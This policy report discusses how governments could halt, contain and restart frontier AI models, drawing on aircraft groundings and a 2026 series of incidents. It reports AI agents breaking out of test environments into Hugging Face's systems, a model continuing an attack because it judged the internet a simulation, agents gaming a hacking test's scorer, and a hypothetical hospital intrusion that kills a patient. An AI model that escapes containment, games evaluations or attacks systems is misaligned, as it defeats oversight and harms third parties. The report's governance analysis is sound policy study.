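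Even with good evidence, officials need to decide what would justify a halt. Tech Policy Press describes an approach based on incremental risk, usually understood as the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Officials could instead set a fixed limit on what any model may do. A dangerous model can stay on sale under the incremental approach if its rivals are equally dangerous, while a fixed limit might require officials to withdraw all of them. Small Wars Journal (2026) concluded after the June order that there was no independent technical standard or process for settling disputes about what justifies a halt.

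### Which kinds of AI a government can stop

Developers can turn off a model that runs on their own servers, as Anthropic did within hours in June. Customers can buy similar controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can stop one AI agent or a company's whole account by blocking the credentials the agents need.

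A government should order only what a developer can do. In June, Anthropic had no way to exclude foreigners without also excluding Americans. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that the order did not prevent an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no order to the developer can retrieve every copy. The FAA keeps a register of American aircraft, but no government has a list of everyone holding a copy of a model. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off* also argues that a legal power to halt a model may come too late if its abilities have already spread. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Such chips could eventually let a government stop copied models too, but they would do little about models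 running on the ordinary chips people already own.

Training is harder to see from outside. A regulator can observe a data centre's size and power use, but the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. The research model in the Hugging Face case was never meant for release, and its agents had begun misusing OpenAI's systems while it was still in training. A regulator with power only over releases would have had no release to block.

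Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain AI development in ways that independent auditors can check. This is plausible for a developer that lets the auditors in, but much less so for one that hides a training run, because the auditors must first find the computers.

A short pause in training does not have to destroy any work. Developers save copies of a model as they train it. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview and restarted from an earlier copy. A short pause mainly delays the work and leaves chips idle.

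### How to show that a model is safe to restart

The FAA eventually listed the repairs that each 737 MAX needed. Nobody has an equivalent list for AI, so OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own conditions for restarting. Their precautions were sensible, but neither company needed anyone else's approval. OpenAI required monitoring when its most capable models were trained with access to software tools. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it looked for more evidence from smaller ones. Anthropic had resumed most of its training by then, but kept some high-risk tasks on hold until staff had reviewed them.

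Regulators could require a model to pass a safety test, but a model may behave differently when it detects one. One of Anthropic's models wrongly concluded that the real internet was a simulation and continued its attack. Some of OpenAI's agents read about how the hacking test worked and adapted their behaviour to what they thought the scoring program would score highly. An aircraft can't detect a test and change how it flies, so a successful test flight is more reliable evidence than a model's good behaviour in a test.

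Another option is to contain the problem without knowing its cause, as Boeing did when it put the 787's battery in a steel box. Developers could show that a test has no route to the internet and that a monitor will stop a model that tries to leave the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers for both. Officials could check these conditions much sooner than they could find out why a model misbehaved.

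Containment is less certain for AI than for a fire, because AI agents can search for a way out. OpenAI had tested the barrier that its agents got through. It says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, and the next incident may look different.

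Governments would also need someone to judge whether a developer had met the conditions. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). An agency with its own testers would depend less on the developer than Japan's nuclear regulator did on Chubu Electric.

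### No state of design

No country has the role in AI that the United States has for Boeing aircraft, and neither Washington nor Beijing would accept the other's order to stop. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to coordinate their safety rules and share advanced chips with each other, while denying those chips to adversaries. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards. Until China joined, a training pause within the coalition would give Chinese developers time to catch up, unless the lack of chips slowed them as much as the pause slowed the coalition.

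Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that American export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading. But they think the United States can regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, as they say China and European countries do. That is a good argument for permanent safety rules, because developers can plan for the costs. It is a weaker argument for a long training pause in one country, because that country's developers would fall further behind each month.

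A country acting alone can also protect itself less well from AI models than from unsafe aircraft. When Europe closed its airspace to the 737 MAX in 2019, no MAX could crash there. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market, but the model could still attack European computers from a server elsewhere. The model that attacked Hugging Face was not on sale anywhere, so there was no market to withdraw it from.

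### Who bears the cost

Withdrawing a released model mainly harms its users. After computer-security staff lost access to Anthropic's models in June, a researcher quoted by R Street called the order "an own goal" for national defence. A halt to training or testing affects customers little at first, and the developer bears most of the expense. OpenAI said its safety work after July had brought significant costs and delayed its research.

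If only one developer has to stop, its customers can switch to a rival, much as passengers can fly on another type of aircraft. This limits the harm to users, but the halt achieves little if the rival's model has the same fault. If every American developer has to stop, customers switch to foreign companies or to models with downloadable weights. R Street expects other governments to respond to the June order by building their own AI or finding other suppliers.

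Competition makes a training pause especially damaging for a company that stops alone. An airliner is still useful after six months on the ground, but an AI model may be out of date by then. Anthropic therefore distinguishes a company's own decisions to slow down from coordination across the industry, which it says needs government involvement. It wants a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate to be in place as soon as possible. The bird flu researchers' pause suggests that competitors can stop together voluntarily, but the researchers had far less money at stake.

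### Could a halt power do more harm than good?

R Street warns that now that the export-control power has worked once, any administration can use it against a developer it finds inconvenient. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) also saw the June order as a question of arbitrary power. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression.

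In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier and Lisa Klaassen later examined the kill-switch bills before Congress. They found it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would stop and when it would be justified. They also cited a poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused, so lawmakers may face pressure to act before answering those questions.

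Rasser replies that the government already stops AI models without having clear rules for doing so. In June it acted on one company's unverified claims about another's product. He considers this the kind of capture critics expect from a new agency. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, adequate funding and safeguards against industry influence. Allied countries could eventually accept its findings. Even Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, thought the existing approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI".

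Rasser is right that refusing to pass a law would leave officials with the powers they used in June. But a new agency could still fail by growing too close to the companies it supervises, as Japan's old nuclear regulator and the American offshore drilling agency did despite their legal powers. Specific limits on each order would probably protect developers better than the agency's independence alone. Amodei would restrict the power to his four risks and add protections against political favouritism. The pending FRONTIER Act would set an expiry date for orders and give developers a hearing.

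*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) argues that a shutdown mechanism could itself be dangerous. If hospitals and power companies depend on a model, an attacker who gained control of a built-in switch could disable them all at once. This is a good reason not to give the government a remote switch, but a legal order to the developer doesn't need one, as the June letter showed. Someone could still try to provoke a halt with a false report, so officials would need to check the evidence themselves.

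### An incident in its first 72 hours

Suppose a hospital group in Ohio finds at 9 a.m. that an intruder has disabled its patient records. Treatment is delayed and one patient dies. By noon, investigators trace the intrusion to an unreleased model that a frontier developer was testing. The Commerce Department takes charge, with technical advice from CAISI.

Officials first need to know whether the attack is over. The developer says it has stopped the test, but other copies of the model may still be running, possibly on someone else's computers. Officials ask the developer to stop all use of the model, secure the weights and preserve every transcript. They also ask to send in their own specialists, because they can't verify any of this from outside. The developer's products can stay on sale for now if they use a different model or have safeguards that the test lacked.

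On Tuesday afternoon, officials ask the four other leading developers whether they use the same testing company, software or training methods, and whether anyone monitors their tests as they run. Anthropic's July review, which found three incidents by the second day but missed a fourth, suggests how quickly the developers could answer. By Wednesday night, two of the four report that their models recently tried unsuccessfully to leave a test. Somewhat like a second crash, but without more victims, these reports make a shared fault much more likely, though officials still don't know what the fault is.

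On Thursday officials have to decide what to stop. Suppose a two-week halt to tests of agents without safeguards would cost each of the four developers $10 million, and a repeat of the incident would do $1 billion of harm. The halt is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a repeat by more than 4 percentage points ($40 million ÷ $1 billion). Withdrawing every released model might cost users $500 million a day, or $7 billion over two weeks, which is more than the harm it would prevent even if a repeat were otherwise certain. These figures are invented, but the wider halt would probably cost much more in practice too. Officials would need evidence of a far greater danger, or of a fault in the released models, to justify it.

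Officials then need a legal power to order a halt. Another export-control letter could keep foreigners away from the models but would not stop American staff from testing them. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would need a separate finding of imminent catastrophic risk for each developer. So on Thursday evening they would probably have to request a voluntary halt, as Japan's prime minister did at Hamaoka. The companies have good reason to agree after a death, particularly if their rivals are stopping too. Chinese developers receive the same warning but no order, and they may ignore it.

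The officials should publish the request, its reasons and an exit condition by 9 a.m. on Friday. Each developer could resume testing once an outside specialist had confirmed that the test was sealed off and that a live monitor could stop it. The model that attacked the hospitals would stay off until investigators could explain its behaviour.

That explanation could take much longer than 72 hours. On 30 July Anthropic described its own break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intends). A month later it said both kinds of failure had caused them. The officials should therefore let the general halt expire after two weeks unless they publish new evidence for extending it.
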